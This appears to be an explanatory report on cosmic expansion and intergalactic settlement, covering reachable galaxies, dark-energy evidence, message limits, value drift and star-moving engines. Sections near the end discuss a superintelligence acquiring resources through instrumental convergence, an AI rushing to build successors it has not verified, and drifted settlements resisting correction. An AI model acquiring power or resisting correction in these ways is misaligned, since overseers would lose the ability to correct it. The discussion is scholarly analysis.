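Even light sent today can never reach a target more than 16.5 billion light-years away, because the gap grows too fast. The Hubble radius will eventually level off at 17.3 billion light-years, measured as the actual distance at that time, and will from then on coincide with the edge of the affectable universe.

### Ships slower than light

A ship that always moves at a fraction $f$ of light speed, relative to the galaxies it is passing, gets $f$ times as far as light. At half light speed it can reach 8.2 billion light-years. The number of galaxies it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed, so it can reach an eighth as many as light can at half light speed, and a thousandth as many at a tenth. A ship slower than about 0.2 percent of light speed can't escape the Milky Way from here, at least by a direct route.

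A coasting ship slows relative to the galaxies around it because it keeps overtaking galaxies that are moving away from its starting point. Its momentum relative to those galaxies falls in proportion to $1/a$, where $a$ is the scale factor, which measures how much space has expanded. A ship launched at half the speed of light is passing the local galaxies at 28 percent of light speed by the time $a$ has doubled.

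For this reason, Armstrong and Sandberg found a range of only 4 billion light-years for coasting probes launched at half light speed. With the slightly newer cosmological measurements that Ord used, the range is about 4.3 billion. A ship that kept re-accelerating to half light speed would therefore reach about seven times as many galaxies as one that coasted. At 99 percent of light speed, coasting shortens the range by only about an eighth.

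Settlers could keep up their speed by stopping at galaxies along the way and launching new ships. The route would zigzag because galaxies lie along filaments with large empty regions between them. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) measured the detour on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies. With no hop longer than 60 million light-years, the shortest route to a galaxy was on average only 1.1 percent longer than a straight line. Settlers who travel in hops can therefore fairly be described as moving at a steady fraction of light speed, provided that their machines work again after every stop.

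### The cost of waiting

The radius of the affectable universe is now shrinking by about one light-year a year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is about $3/(16.5\times10^9)$, or roughly one part in 5 billion. About three galaxies slip out of reach each year. Ord works out the loss for longer delays:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
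| 50 million years | 1% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the Local Group |

The figure for a billion years is rounded up from about 17 percent. The percentages hardly depend on the ships' speed, because the region that slower ships can reach is smaller at the start but shrinks at the same relative rate.

Once the universe is about 150 billion years old, light leaving the Local Group will no longer be able to reach even the nearest group outside it. Ord cites earlier estimates of 100 to 175 billion years. For ships limited to 2 percent of light speed, the Local Group becomes isolated after about 80 billion years. Anyone who has not left by then will be limited to the Local Group's 55 galaxies, which will eventually merge into one, instead of 20 billion.

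Ships leaving now at the speed of light could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion. Stars would still be forming when they arrived, and the smallest of today's stars would still be burning.

### Care or haste

Losing three galaxies a year from reach is an enormous loss by human standards. Bostrom (2003) made a similar point about lives in *Astronomical Waste*. If the local supercluster has 10¹³ stars, and each could support ten billion people who live for a century, every second of delay in settling it means tens of trillions fewer lives. Most of that loss comes from stars burning with nobody there to use their light, whereas Ord counts galaxies moving out of reach.

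Bostrom and Ord both conclude that safety matters more than speed. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, if the aim is to maximize the total number of good lives. Ord compares proportions and finds that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion, or improves what the settlers go on to do in each galaxy by that much. A long delay can also be worthwhile if it leads to faster ships. Going from 50 to 51 percent of light speed adds 6 percent to the number of reachable galaxies, which is worth a wait of over 300 million years.

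The wasted starlight may also matter less than Bostrom suggests. A star turns less than 0.1 percent of its mass into light over its life, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. Ord points out that if settlers could use any reasonable fraction of a star's mass, the light lost before they arrived would make little difference. This depends on engineering that nobody has designed, but the settlers would have billions of years to develop it.

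The argument for patience works only if waiting is safe. A civilization confined to one planet with a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century loses, on average, one millionth of its future each year, which is 5,000 times what it loses to cosmic expansion. That risk is a good reason to settle a few nearby stars soon, but it doesn't justify launching badly designed probes at distant galaxies. The comparison assumes that losing half the galaxies is half as bad as losing them all. Someone who thinks a few thousand galaxies are enough for any worthwhile purpose has even less reason to rush to distant ones.

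### The evidence that dark energy is changing

All these distances and deadlines depend on dark energy keeping a constant density, which means that $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is exactly −1. Dark energy thins out as space expands if $w$ is above −1 and grows denser if $w$ is below −1.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope instrument with 5,000 robotically positioned optical fibres, has tested this by mapping millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain comoving distance apart. The apparent size of that distance at different depths in space records how the universe has expanded. To look for change, astronomers fit the formula

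$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a),$$

where $w_0$ is the value today and $w_a$ sets how fast it has been changing.

A changing $w$ fits DESI's second set of results, published in 2025, better than a constant one. When those results are combined with measurements of the cosmic background radiation, the advantage is 3.1 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 500 tries if dark energy were constant. Adding observations of exploding stars (supernovae) gives between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require 5 to claim a discovery. In the best fit, dark energy grew denser until about five billion years ago and has been thinning out since.

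Leauthaud and Riess (2025), in *Looking beyond lambda*, make the strongest case for taking DESI's signal of changing dark energy seriously. They note that the signal has grown since DESI's first results in 2024 and does not depend on any single distance measurement. They also see it as part of a wider failure of the standard model, which, when fitted to the background radiation, predicts an expansion rate of about 67 kilometres a second per megaparsec. Measurements of nearby galaxies give about 73, and years of checking have not removed the disagreement. But Leauthaud and Riess acknowledge that the kind of changing dark energy DESI suggests would make the disagreement worse, so it can't be the whole explanation.

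Other astronomers suspect that the signal comes from the supernova data. In *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?*, Capozziello, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) traced much of it to nearby supernovae in the catalogue that gave the 4.2 figure. When they left those out, constant dark energy fitted well again. A reanalysis of the same catalogue had already lowered its figure from 4.2 to 3.2. However, Capozziello and colleagues also describe another group's correction of supernova brightness for the age of the exploding stars. This correction makes the conflict with constant dark energy much stronger and suggests that the expansion may no longer be accelerating.

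In 2026, whether dark energy appeared constant or changing still depended on the choice of data. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (Xu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two possibilities using six combinations of observations. The background radiation combined with DESI did not clearly favor either. Replacing DESI with an older galaxy survey moderately favored constant dark energy. The data favored changing dark energy mainly when they included supernovae calibrated to the high local expansion rate, or a separate set of galaxy measurements that disagrees with DESI about nearby distances. Even then, the change was of a different kind, with the expansion of space accelerating faster today than in the DESI fit.

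Xu and colleagues found that almost the same data in which the DESI team had favored varying dark energy by 3.1 standard deviations did not clearly favor either varying or constant dark energy. The results are compatible because the DESI figure measures how much the fit improves when $w$ can vary, while Xu and colleagues' method also penalizes a flexible formula for all the values that would have fitted badly. On this evidence, constant dark energy is still a reasonable working assumption, but a much less secure one than when Ord wrote. Leauthaud and Riess expected DESI's third set of results in 2027.

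### What a change would do to the edge

The radii in the following table are new calculations that use Ord's values for the present densities and expansion rate and change only the past and future behaviour of dark energy.

| Dark energy | Radius of the affectable universe | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ stays at −1.1 | 14.3 billion light-years | Expansion tears everything apart in about 115 billion years |
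| $w$ stays at −1 | 16.5 billion light-years | Bound groups of galaxies last, each isolated from the others |
| $w$ stays at −0.9 | 19.4 billion light-years | The same, but isolation comes later |
| $w$ rises above −1/3 for good | No limit | Expansion slows, and light can reach any galaxy |

A 10 percent error in $w$ would therefore shrink the reachable volume by about a third or increase it by nearly two thirds. The dispute over the expansion rate matters less. If the local measurements are right and the mix of matter and dark energy is the same, the reachable radius is about 15.2 billion light-years.

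Values of $w$ below −1 lead to the Big Rip, in which the expansion eventually pulls apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Ord notes that a civilization in such a universe would have to be much less patient. The DESI fit puts $w$ below −1 in the distant past but above −1 and rising today, so it gives no particular reason to expect a Big Rip.

If the DESI formula also held in the future, the edge would disappear. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found best-fitting values of −0.77 for $w_0$ and −0.78 for $w_a$. With these values, dark energy would almost vanish by the time space is five times its present size. Light leaving today would pass the standard limit of 16.5 billion light-years in about 30 billion years and reach twice that distance in about 100 billion. This shows how much the limit depends on what we assume about dark energy's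 future. It is not a forecast, because the formula is a straight line fitted to the past and the data give no evidence that the line continues.

Predicting how space will expand requires a model of dark energy. Gialamas and colleagues modeled it as the energy of a field rolling slowly down an energy curve shaped like that of the Higgs field in particle physics. Depending on the curve's lowest point, the energy can settle at a positive value, in which case the expansion of space accelerates forever, or become negative. Negative energy would eventually halt the expansion and make space contract until it collapsed. Their fit gave a 93.8 percent probability to the negative case.

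The 93.8 percent figure assumes that the model is correct, so it is not the overall chance that the universe will collapse. It also relies on the supernova catalogue from before the reanalysis. After a penalty for extra parameters, the model improves on constant dark energy by less than the simple formula does. If the universe did collapse, galaxies would move back towards each other, and ships could reach some that are now receding too fast. But all projects would have to finish before the collapse ended, including those inside the Local Group, which have no such deadline in the standard model.

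Even a universe without an edge might not offer unlimited resources. Ord points out that most matter may have decayed by the time ships reach the farthest places, leaving scattered particles that take more energy to collect than they yield. The settlers would also eventually meet another civilization.

### Rival civilizations

Other civilizations could limit expansion in the standard model too. Any that set out today from within 33 billion light-years could reach at least some of the galaxies we could reach. Olson calculates how much would be left for a young civilization that sets out as soon as it sees another just beginning to spread. He assumes that both expand at the same speed, that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that they neither share nor fight.

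The older civilization's head start is larger than it looks to the younger one. If the older civilization expands at half the speed of light, it has already come halfway by the time the light from its departure reaches the younger one. At 99 percent of the speed of light, it has come nearly all the way. Their territories meet at the places both reach at the same moment, and this boundary curves around the younger civilization's side.

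For a rival that started 3 billion light-years away, Olson's formula and Ord's density of galaxies give these numbers:

| Speed of both civilizations | Galaxies without a rival | Galaxies left with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5$c$ | 2.2 billion | 770 million |
| 0.75$c$ | 7.4 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 0.9$c$ | 12.8 billion | 820 million |
| 0.99$c$ | 17 billion | 110 million |

Above about three quarters of the speed of light, faster ships leave a latecomer with less of the universe, because they help the civilization that started first even more. Olson finds that the rival's distance makes little difference. The amount left to the latecomer differs by less than a factor of two between a rival just outside our supercluster and one 8 billion light-years away. If two rivals were visible 90 degrees apart in the sky, a latecomer expanding faster than 76 percent of light speed would meet a boundary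 in every direction.

Waiting also loses more territory when there is a rival. In the example at 0.75$c$, each year of delay reduces the latecomer's final territory by about one part in 900 million, six times the loss from cosmic expansion alone. Losing 1 percent would still take about nine million years, so there would be plenty of time to prepare carefully even with a visible competitor.

Olson's assumptions favor the latecomer because they leave out rivals whose light has not arrived yet, and a rival seen at a later stage would already hold more territory. Nobody has found such a civilization, but Ord points out that a patient one could hide by delaying visible engineering until its light could no longer warn anyone ahead of it. Rivals could therefore set the limit anywhere inside the affectable universe, and a civilization might discover that limit only when it reached a galaxy that others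 had already settled.

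## Keeping a civilization in contact across galaxies

Settlers spreading through billions of galaxies would all start with the goals and plans they carried from home. To keep following one plan or obeying one government, they would have to exchange messages, which cannot travel faster than light. Inside a galaxy, this means long waits. Between distant galaxies, the expansion of space also limits how many messages can ever arrive, and no message from most settlements could reach home.

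### From minutes to millions of years

A radio message takes 3 to 22 minutes to get from Earth to Mars, and about four hours to get to Neptune. A government on Earth could run colonies at either distance if it let the people there handle emergencies. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and anyone who sent a question to the Andromeda galaxy would wait about five million years for an answer. To a mind thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, that wait would feel like 50 billion years.

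Places this far apart can still share discoveries and make very slow decisions together. A government of the Milky Way could decide which stars to save for the distant future, because that choice can wait a few hundred thousand years. It could not respond in time to help a star system whose collectors had started to collide.

Cosmic expansion will not cut off contact within the Local Group, because gravity holds its galaxies together. Ord expects the Milky Way and Andromeda to have merged by the time other groups are out of reach, and the remaining dwarf galaxies to have joined them by about 450 billion years after the Big Bang. The longest delays would then be the time signals take to cross one large galaxy.

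### A budget of 16.6 billion light-years

Beyond the Local Group, the number of possible messages is finite. Olson (2022) counted them in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treating the radius of the affectable universe as the total distance available for travel. He puts this radius at 16.6 billion light-years, slightly more than Ord does. Everything that takes time reduces the remaining distance by the comoving distance light could have covered meanwhile.

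Suppose settlers travel at a steady fraction $v$ of light speed to a galaxy at comoving distance $R$. Light could have gone $R/v$ in that time, so the trip costs $R/v$. Each message between the new settlement and home then costs another $R$. If $R_n$ is the distance at which exactly $n$ messages fit, one after another, the budget is

$$\frac{R_n}{v} + nR_n = R_{\max}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_n = \frac{vR_{\max}}{1+vn}.$$

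While a ship travels at half the speed of light to a galaxy 3 billion light-years away, light covers 6 billion light-years. Light sent after the ship arrives can only ever cover another 10.6 billion, which is enough for three one-way messages between the settlers and home. The settlers can report their arrival, receive an answer and reply to it, but a second answer from home will never reach them.

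Since volume grows as the cube of distance, the share of the final territory that can exchange at least $n$ messages with home is $1/(1+vn)^3$, where $v$ is the settlers' speed as a fraction of light speed. At half light speed, settlers eventually get 8.3 billion light-years from home, but those more than 5.5 billion light-years away, in 70 percent of the territory, can never signal home.

| Speed of settlers | Farthest settlement | Farthest that can report home | Share that can never report | Share that can report and get an answer |
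|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1$c$ | 1.7 billion light-years | 1.5 billion | 25% | 58% |
| 0.26$c$ | 4.3 billion | 3.4 billion | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5$c$ | 8.3 billion | 5.5 billion | 70% | 12.5% |
| 0.8$c$ | 13.3 billion | 7.4 billion | 83% | 6% |
| 0.99$c$ | 16.4 billion | 8.3 billion | 87% | 4% |

If the settlers' ships travel faster than about 0.26$c$, most of the territory they settle is out of contact with home from the day they arrive. That share approaches seven eighths as the ships' speed approaches that of light. At nearly the speed of light, the trip out takes up as much of the maximum distance as the first report's trip back, so a settlement that can report must lie within half that distance. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume. Faster ships increase the number of settlements that home can hear from, but they add more that it can't.

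Relays would not change these limits, because a message passed from galaxy to galaxy cannot overtake one sent directly. Entangled particles would not help either, since they cannot carry a message by themselves. A chain of settlements could therefore link two galaxies that can never exchange messages, even though each settlement is in contact with its neighbours. Olson compares settling the region beyond contact, as seen from home, to settling the inside of a black hole.

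Nearby galaxies could exchange far more messages with the Milky Way than distant ones could. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, is about 6 million light-years away and could exchange about 2,770 messages, or nearly 1,400 questions and their answers. The nearest separate group of galaxies, at 11 million light-years, could exchange about 1,510, and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million, only about 70. At half light speed, if galaxies are evenly spread, only about 17,000 of the 2.2 billion within reach could exchange a hundred messages with home.

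These numbers are upper limits because they assume that both sides always answer immediately. The exchanges also slow down as space expands. Roughly half of the messages between the Milky Way and NGC 300 would take place in the next 12 billion years, and the rest would be spread over more than 100 billion.

### Orders that still arrive

A settlement that can never report home may still receive instructions. A message will arrive eventually if it leaves while the affectable universe is still large enough to contain its destination. The times below are new calculations from Ord's cosmological figures, counted from today:

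| Distance of the settlement | Last moment to send a message that will arrive | Arrival of settlers at 0.5$c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million light-years | 137 billion years | 12 million years |
| 230 million | 74 billion years | 470 million years |
| 1 billion | 48 billion years | 2.2 billion years |
| 5 billion | 20 billion years | 16 billion years |
| 7 billion | 15 billion years | 32 billion years |

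A government at home could send advice to the settlement at 5 billion light-years for more than four billion years after the settlers landed, but it would not know whether they had landed. Their first report would reach home about 41 billion years from now, 21 billion years too late for a reply to reach them.

If settlers travelled to a galaxy 7 billion light-years away, the last message that could reach them would leave home long before they arrived. On their first day there, they would receive broadcasts sent from home about 9 billion years from now. After that, they could only ever receive the next 5 billion years of broadcasts. Ord explains that such signals arrive ever slower, fainter and more stretched in wavelength, so in practice the settlers would lose the broadcasts before receiving all 5 billion years of them.

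Home could use such broadcasts to share scientific discoveries or warn of a flaw in the original plan, but it could not adjust its orders to what the settlers found. Even the simplest supervision requires a report and an answer, and at half light speed that exchange is possible in only an eighth of the territory. There, the answer typically arrives billions of years after the report was sent.

Settlements could coordinate to some extent without messages. Identical copies of one mind, given the same information, should reach the same decision, much as two friends separated in a crowd may both go back to the entrance. This fails once the copies learn different things. Sandberg gave 80,000 Hours the example of an intergalactic civilization that makes a deal with aliens it meets on one side. The other side may not hear of the deal for a billion years and could meanwhile make deals that contradict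 it. He concluded that a civilization would need to agree on standards and practices before it expanded.

### Why a homebody might want the universe

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to spread through space. It could use the extra resources to compute better ways of running the planet, or to build stronger defences around it. Each addition might help very little, but acquiring more would keep getting easier, so the expansion might never stop.

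The argument is one case of a broader thesis called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Gallow, who has examined the thesis using decision theory, describes it as the claim that many different ends share the same means, such as self-preservation, keeping one's present desires and acquiring resources. Even if the thesis were broadly right, there would be exceptions, such as a superintelligence that wanted to leave nature untouched and so had little reason to take other galaxies apart.

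Olson quotes Bostrom's argument and replies that a superintelligence with purely local aims would gain nothing from regions that cannot signal home. A computer there could solve a problem but never send back the answer. Up to seven eighths of the territory would be worthless to such a superintelligence, and since settling it would still take resources, Olson expects the superintelligence to expand only into regions that can signal home.

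His reply covers defence as well as computing. If settlers reach a galaxy too late to signal home, any hostile fleet that passes through after them is also too late to reach home, so settling there does nothing to protect it. The region that can supply raw materials is smaller still. If ships carry matter home at the same speed as the settlers travelled out, the matter can come from at most half the maximum distance the settlers could reach, because the trip has to be made in both directions. Whatever the speed, that is an eighth of the volume they could settle.

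A superintelligence that is unsure about cosmology, however, would probably value distant galaxies at more than zero. Olson assumes that dark energy has a constant density. If it faded enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, distant settlements could eventually send messages and resources home. Even a small chance of this would give the far galaxies some expected value, and by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching a probe to every galaxy in range would take a few hours of one star's energy output. Distant galaxies could also be useful in bargaining if a rival within contact cared what happened there. So although Olson has shown that most of the universe would be useless for local aims if the standard cosmological model holds, a cautious superintelligence might still launch the probes.

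Olson also describes expansion that does not depend on home. The settlers of each galaxy might find their own reason to settle the next, and expansion would continue even if those reasons changed completely along the way. A civilization could therefore fill the reachable universe without a common purpose. Olson suggests that the founders could still value settlements they would never hear from, as people care about descendants who will live long after them.

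### Copying goals without mistakes

If the founders wanted every galaxy to pursue the same aims, they would have to build those aims into the probes. The danger is value drift, a gradual change in the settlers' aims, which could come from copying errors, competition between settlements or the settlers' own decisions.

Copying errors are the easiest of these to prevent. Olson notes that people often estimate the information in a human brain at hundreds of terabytes, so suppose that a settlement's mind and goals take up 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. Suppose also that every year one bit in a million flips in each stored copy, and that a machine then compares the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. With three copies, about 3,000 bits a year would still come out wrong. With $2k+1$ copies, the chance of a wrong majority for any one bit is about

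$$\binom{2k+1}{k+1}\,p^{\,k+1},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the bit flips in a single copy. For 15 copies this is 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If each of 20 billion galaxies kept such an archive for ten billion years, the chance of a single uncorrected error in any of them would be about one in a billion. At the densities that Olson cites for present-day DNA storage, 15 copies would weigh around a hundredth of a gram.

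A probe that shuts down for the flight cannot make yearly repairs to its data. If one bit in a hundred flipped before it restarted, 15 copies would leave about 600 errors, but 31 copies would reduce the chance of even one error to about three in a billion. Practical error-correcting codes do better than simple repetition. These figures hold only if errors strike each copy independently. If a design fault damaged the same bit in every copy, comparing the copies would not correct it.

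Settlers with perfect copies of the same goals could still act differently. They would have to apply an instruction to protect conscious life, for example, to creatures and machines that its writers never imagined. Two settlements could interpret the same text differently, as two courts can with the same constitution, and neither could ask the writers what they meant. Much of the risk lies in how minds that keep learning interpret a goal, and error correction protects only its wording.

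### Selection among settlers

Settlements that expand fastest claim the most galaxies, so evolution can favor traits that speed expansion. Robin Hanson's argument that colonists would come to care only about expansion applies best to civilizations that spread by many short hops. At 60 million light-years a hop, crossing 8.2 billion light-years takes about 137 generations of settlers. If each founding had a 1 percent chance of changing the settlers' goals, the chance of keeping the original goals through all 137 would be only 25 percent. With the two or three rounds of copying that Armstrong and Sandberg propose, it would be at least 97 percent.

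Selection would then favour changes that speed up expansion. Settlers who lost interest in expanding would no longer be at the frontier, while those who put all their resources into faster ships would found more settlements like their own. Selection could begin before the first launch, because the groups most worried about the risks would tend to leave last.

Settlers with other aims would not necessarily lose this race. They could expand as fast as anyone and turn to those aims only after the frontier had moved past them. The instructions to do so would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. Even if the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a million, the settlers would fall behind by only 8,000 light-years, less than a tenth of the width of the Milky Way, over a journey of 8 billion light-years. The accelerating expansion of space also limits how long the race can last, and therefore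 how much a tiny advantage can grow.

This strategy requires settlers to behave like pure expansionists for billions of years and then stop. A machine could do this if its makers knew how to give it a lasting goal. Setting aside part of each galaxy for other purposes before the frontier had passed would slow launches, which would be a much greater disadvantage against competitors than carrying a few extra grams of instructions.

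### Locking values in

A superintelligence would have its own reason to resist drift, because it is more likely to achieve its present aims if its later versions still share them. It should therefore check any successor carefully before handing over control. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes a possible exception, suggested by Caspar Oesterheld, in which even a single AI that controlled the whole Earth might fear competition from aliens and rush to build more powerful successors before it could verify that they shared its goals. Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent such drift, because the successor may be too complex for its maker to check in the time available.

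Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution with human-level AI could remain stable by storing a complicated set of values digitally, preserving it with error correction and keeping copies in many places in case a disaster destroyed some. They argue that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could then interrupt the institution. Spreading across galaxies would make it much harder to destroy by accident but would protect it less against deliberate action, since the settlers are intelligent and anyone they meet may be too.

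Neighbouring settlements could help keep each other stable. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that, judging by the past, civilizations do not seem to become more likely to collapse as they age. He takes this as a sign that most collapses are bad luck, and the best protection against bad luck is to have backups, so that when one civilization fails, others can resettle its part of space. Settlements in galaxies a few million light-years apart could also compare their goals and notice if one of them had changed. This helps only if the others can act on the difference, and the changed settlement may not want to be corrected.

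Drift might also be an improvement. Ord says it is unclear whether drift would generally be good or bad. A forum essay, *The most important thing we'll ever do*, points out that nearly every past society made serious moral errors, including slavery, and that people today are probably making others. If settlers carried such an error with them, perfect copying would spread it irreversibly through the universe. To avoid this, founders might lock in a procedure for revising the goals instead of the goals themselves. Settlements would then apply it to different evidence and probably reach different conclusions, so the founders would have to accept some divergence to be able to correct their mistakes.

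On this evidence, goals could probably last for billions of years if the founders specified them well and limited the number of generations of copying. The storage problem has a known solution, but nobody has shown how to specify a goal that a learning mind will always interpret the same way. The home civilization could not correct a badly specified goal in galaxies it could not hear from.

### Conflict at a distance

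If settlements did drift apart, those within reach of each other could come into conflict. An attack between galaxies would be slow and based on outdated information. Suppose a fleet leaves at 99 percent of light speed for a galaxy 6 million light-years away. The attackers see the galaxy as it was 6 million years before launch, and the flight takes about another 6 million years, so the defenders have had about 12 million years to change by the time the fleet arrives. The defenders see the launch only about 61,000 years before its arrival. If the fleet flew at half light speed, they would have 6 million years to prepare.

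The defenders would have a whole galaxy's resources against whatever the attackers could carry. They could scatter dust in the fleet's path, and even small grains would be deadly to fast ships. Destroying things would still be much easier than conquering them. A one-kilogram projectile at 99 percent of light speed carries as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT. A swarm of thin collectors around a star would be an easy target for an attacker with accurate enough aim.

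Settlements could also attack each other with messages, which travel at the speed of light and take far fewer resources to send than a fleet. Ord warns that while galaxies remain in contact, problems of ideology or war could spread between them and cause disasters across a large region of space. Identical copies of a settlement protect a civilization against accidents, but they would be especially vulnerable to these attacks, because an argument or software that corrupted one copy could corrupt them all.

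The expansion of space eventually ends these conflicts by putting each group of galaxies out of reach of the others. Ord suggests that settlements might then have more freedom in how they govern themselves, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. Galaxies bound by gravity would never have that protection, so the inhabitants of the Local Group would have to keep dealing with one another for as long as they survived.

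## Moving stars closer before expansion carries them away

A civilization could try to keep energy within reach by moving distant stars closer before expansion cuts the Local Group off from everything else. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposed surrounding each star with a Dyson swarm and using the star's own light to push it towards the centre of the civilization, where gravity would hold it.

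A civilization has a reason to move stars closer only if it wants its energy in one place. Settlers who are content to live where they land can use a distant star without moving it.

### Pushing a star with its own light

Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of a star's light becomes energy of motion. If the star has mass $M$ and luminosity $L$, its kinetic energy after a time $\Delta t$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}Mv^2 = \eta L\,\Delta t$, so its speed is

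$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2\eta L\,\Delta t}{M}}.$$

At full efficiency, a star like the Sun reaches about 0.012$c$ after a billion years. Speed grows as the square root of time, so reaching twice that speed takes four billion years. The push is strong enough to matter at 50 megaparsecs (163 million light-years), where the average expansion of space carries galaxies away at about 0.011$c$.

Heavier stars are much brighter for their mass and therefore accelerate faster, but they burn out sooner. Hooper's formulas for ordinary stars give these values:

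| Mass (Sun = 1) | Speed after a billion years | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034$c$ | 1.8 billion years |
| 1 | 0.012$c$ | 10 billion years |
| 0.5 | 0.004$c$ | 57 billion years |
| 0.2 | 0.002$c$ | 560 billion years |
| 0.1 | 0.0013$c$ | 3,200 billion years |

The best stars to collect have between 0.2 and 1 solar mass, because a star of two solar masses would usually die on the way and one of a tenth of a solar mass is usually too slow to outrun the expansion. Hooper finds that if settlers and stars can travel at up to 0.1$c$, the civilization could collect stars of this mass from about 50 megaparsecs away, and some from as far as 65. At a top speed of 0.01$c$, the distance falls from 50 megaparsecs to 20, mainly because the settlers take so long to reach the stars.

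Hooper estimates that 30 billion years from now, the total light from stars bound to the Local Group would be several thousand times what it would otherwise have been. A rough check gives a similar factor of about 6,000, because a sphere with a radius of 50 megaparsecs has 125,000 times the volume of one with a radius of 1 megaparsec, but Hooper takes stars in the smaller sphere to be 20 times denser than average.

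These results assume that the builders find each star at the start of its life. A twin of the Sun found halfway through its life would cover less than half the distance before burning out. The results also assume full efficiency, and Hooper does not specify how an advanced civilization would achieve it.

### Why a mirror is too weak

The simplest engine, which Leonid Shkadov proposed in 1987, is a huge mirror that hovers on one side of the star. The mirror lets more light escape on one side than on the other, and the imbalance pushes the star. McInnes finds that such an engine can be stable but has extremely low acceleration.

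Light carries little momentum for its energy. A beam with energy $E$ has momentum $E/c$, so even if the mirror sent all the starlight in one direction, the star's speed would be only

$$v = \frac{L\,\Delta t}{Mc} \approx 7\times10^{-5}\,c$$

after a billion years. Lingam and Loeb (2020), in *Constraints on the abundance of 0.01c stellar engines in the Milky Way*, give half this figure. The difference fits a mirror that lets the light out over a whole hemisphere, because only half of its momentum then points along the line of travel.

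The mirror's efficiency is $v/2c$, or about 0.003 percent after a billion years, and the light carries away the rest of the energy.

### What a rocket has to throw away

A better engine throws matter backwards, because heavy, slow exhaust carries more momentum for the same energy. Hooper suggests using part of the star as propellant. Conservation of momentum again gives the rocket equation, which at speeds far below that of light becomes $v = u\ln R$, where $u$ is the exhaust speed and $R = m_0/m_1$ is the star's starting mass divided by its final mass. As *High speed escape from a circular orbit* (2020) notes, the jet takes energy $\tfrac{1}{2}(m_0-m_1)u^2$. The share of it that ends up in the star's motion is therefore

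$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}m_1v^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}(m_0-m_1)u^2} = \frac{(\ln R)^2}{R-1}.$$

This share peaks at 65 percent, when $R$ is 4.92, which requires the star to expel four fifths of its mass. An engine that varied its exhaust speed to leave the exhaust motionless would waste no energy, but it could not start from rest, and each tenfold gain in speed would require expelling nine tenths of the remaining mass.

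The next table is a new calculation for a Sun-like star that puts a billion years of its full light into the jet:

| Mass thrown away | Jet energy that moves the star | Exhaust speed | Final speed of the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.12$c$ | 0.0012$c$ |
| 10% | 10% | 0.037$c$ | 0.0039$c$ |
| 50% | 48% | 0.016$c$ | 0.011$c$ |
| 80% | 65% | 0.013$c$ | 0.021$c$ |

The last star ends up faster than Hooper's formula allows because so little of its mass is left to move. The speeds in the lower rows are too high because a star dims as it loses mass. By Hooper's formulas, a star cut to half the Sun's mass emits about a sixteenth of the Sun's light.

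Losing mass has one advantage, which Cooper and Rivera (2024) point out in *The Great Star Heist and the Race to Outrun Dark Energy*. An engine could reduce a heavy star to a red dwarf, which lives far longer. They doubt that the lightest stars have enough mass to spare. A star of a tenth of a solar mass can lose only about a fifth of its mass before hydrogen fusion stops.

### How far the stars would get

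A star also has to slow down when it arrives, and Hooper's formula covers only how it speeds up. By that formula, a Sun-like star would be moving at 0.037$c$ after ten billion years, fast enough to fly straight through the Local Group.

The comoving distances below were calculated for this report using Hooper's cosmological figures. They are for a newborn Sun-like star that sets out today and travels for ten billion years. The light-powered rockets put one third of the starlight into the jet, the share that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed their collectors could deliver.

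| Engine | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Hooper's formula at full efficiency | 170 million light-years |
| Light-powered rocket, losing a tenth of its mass | 23 million |
| The same, braking for the second half of the trip | 13 million |
| Light-powered rocket, losing half its mass, with braking | nearly 40 million |
| Perfect mirror | 2 million |

The mirror would move a star less than the distance to Andromeda. The rocket that loses a tenth of its mass would have a range of 23 million light-years instead of 170 million, which cuts the volume within range about 400-fold. If the volume shrinks about as much for smaller stars, the gain in starlight drops from a factor of several thousand to between ten and twenty, and braking reduces it to two or three.

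Builders could do much better by fusing the propellant. Turning hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 percent of its mass as energy, so fusing a tenth of a star yields about as much energy as the star would radiate in its whole life. If all that energy went into the exhaust, the exhaust speed would be 0.118$c$, and expelling that tenth would accelerate the rest of the star to 0.012$c$. The star would then coast about 70 million light-years in ten billion years and need to expel another twentieth of its mass to stop. The gain in starlight would return to the hundreds.

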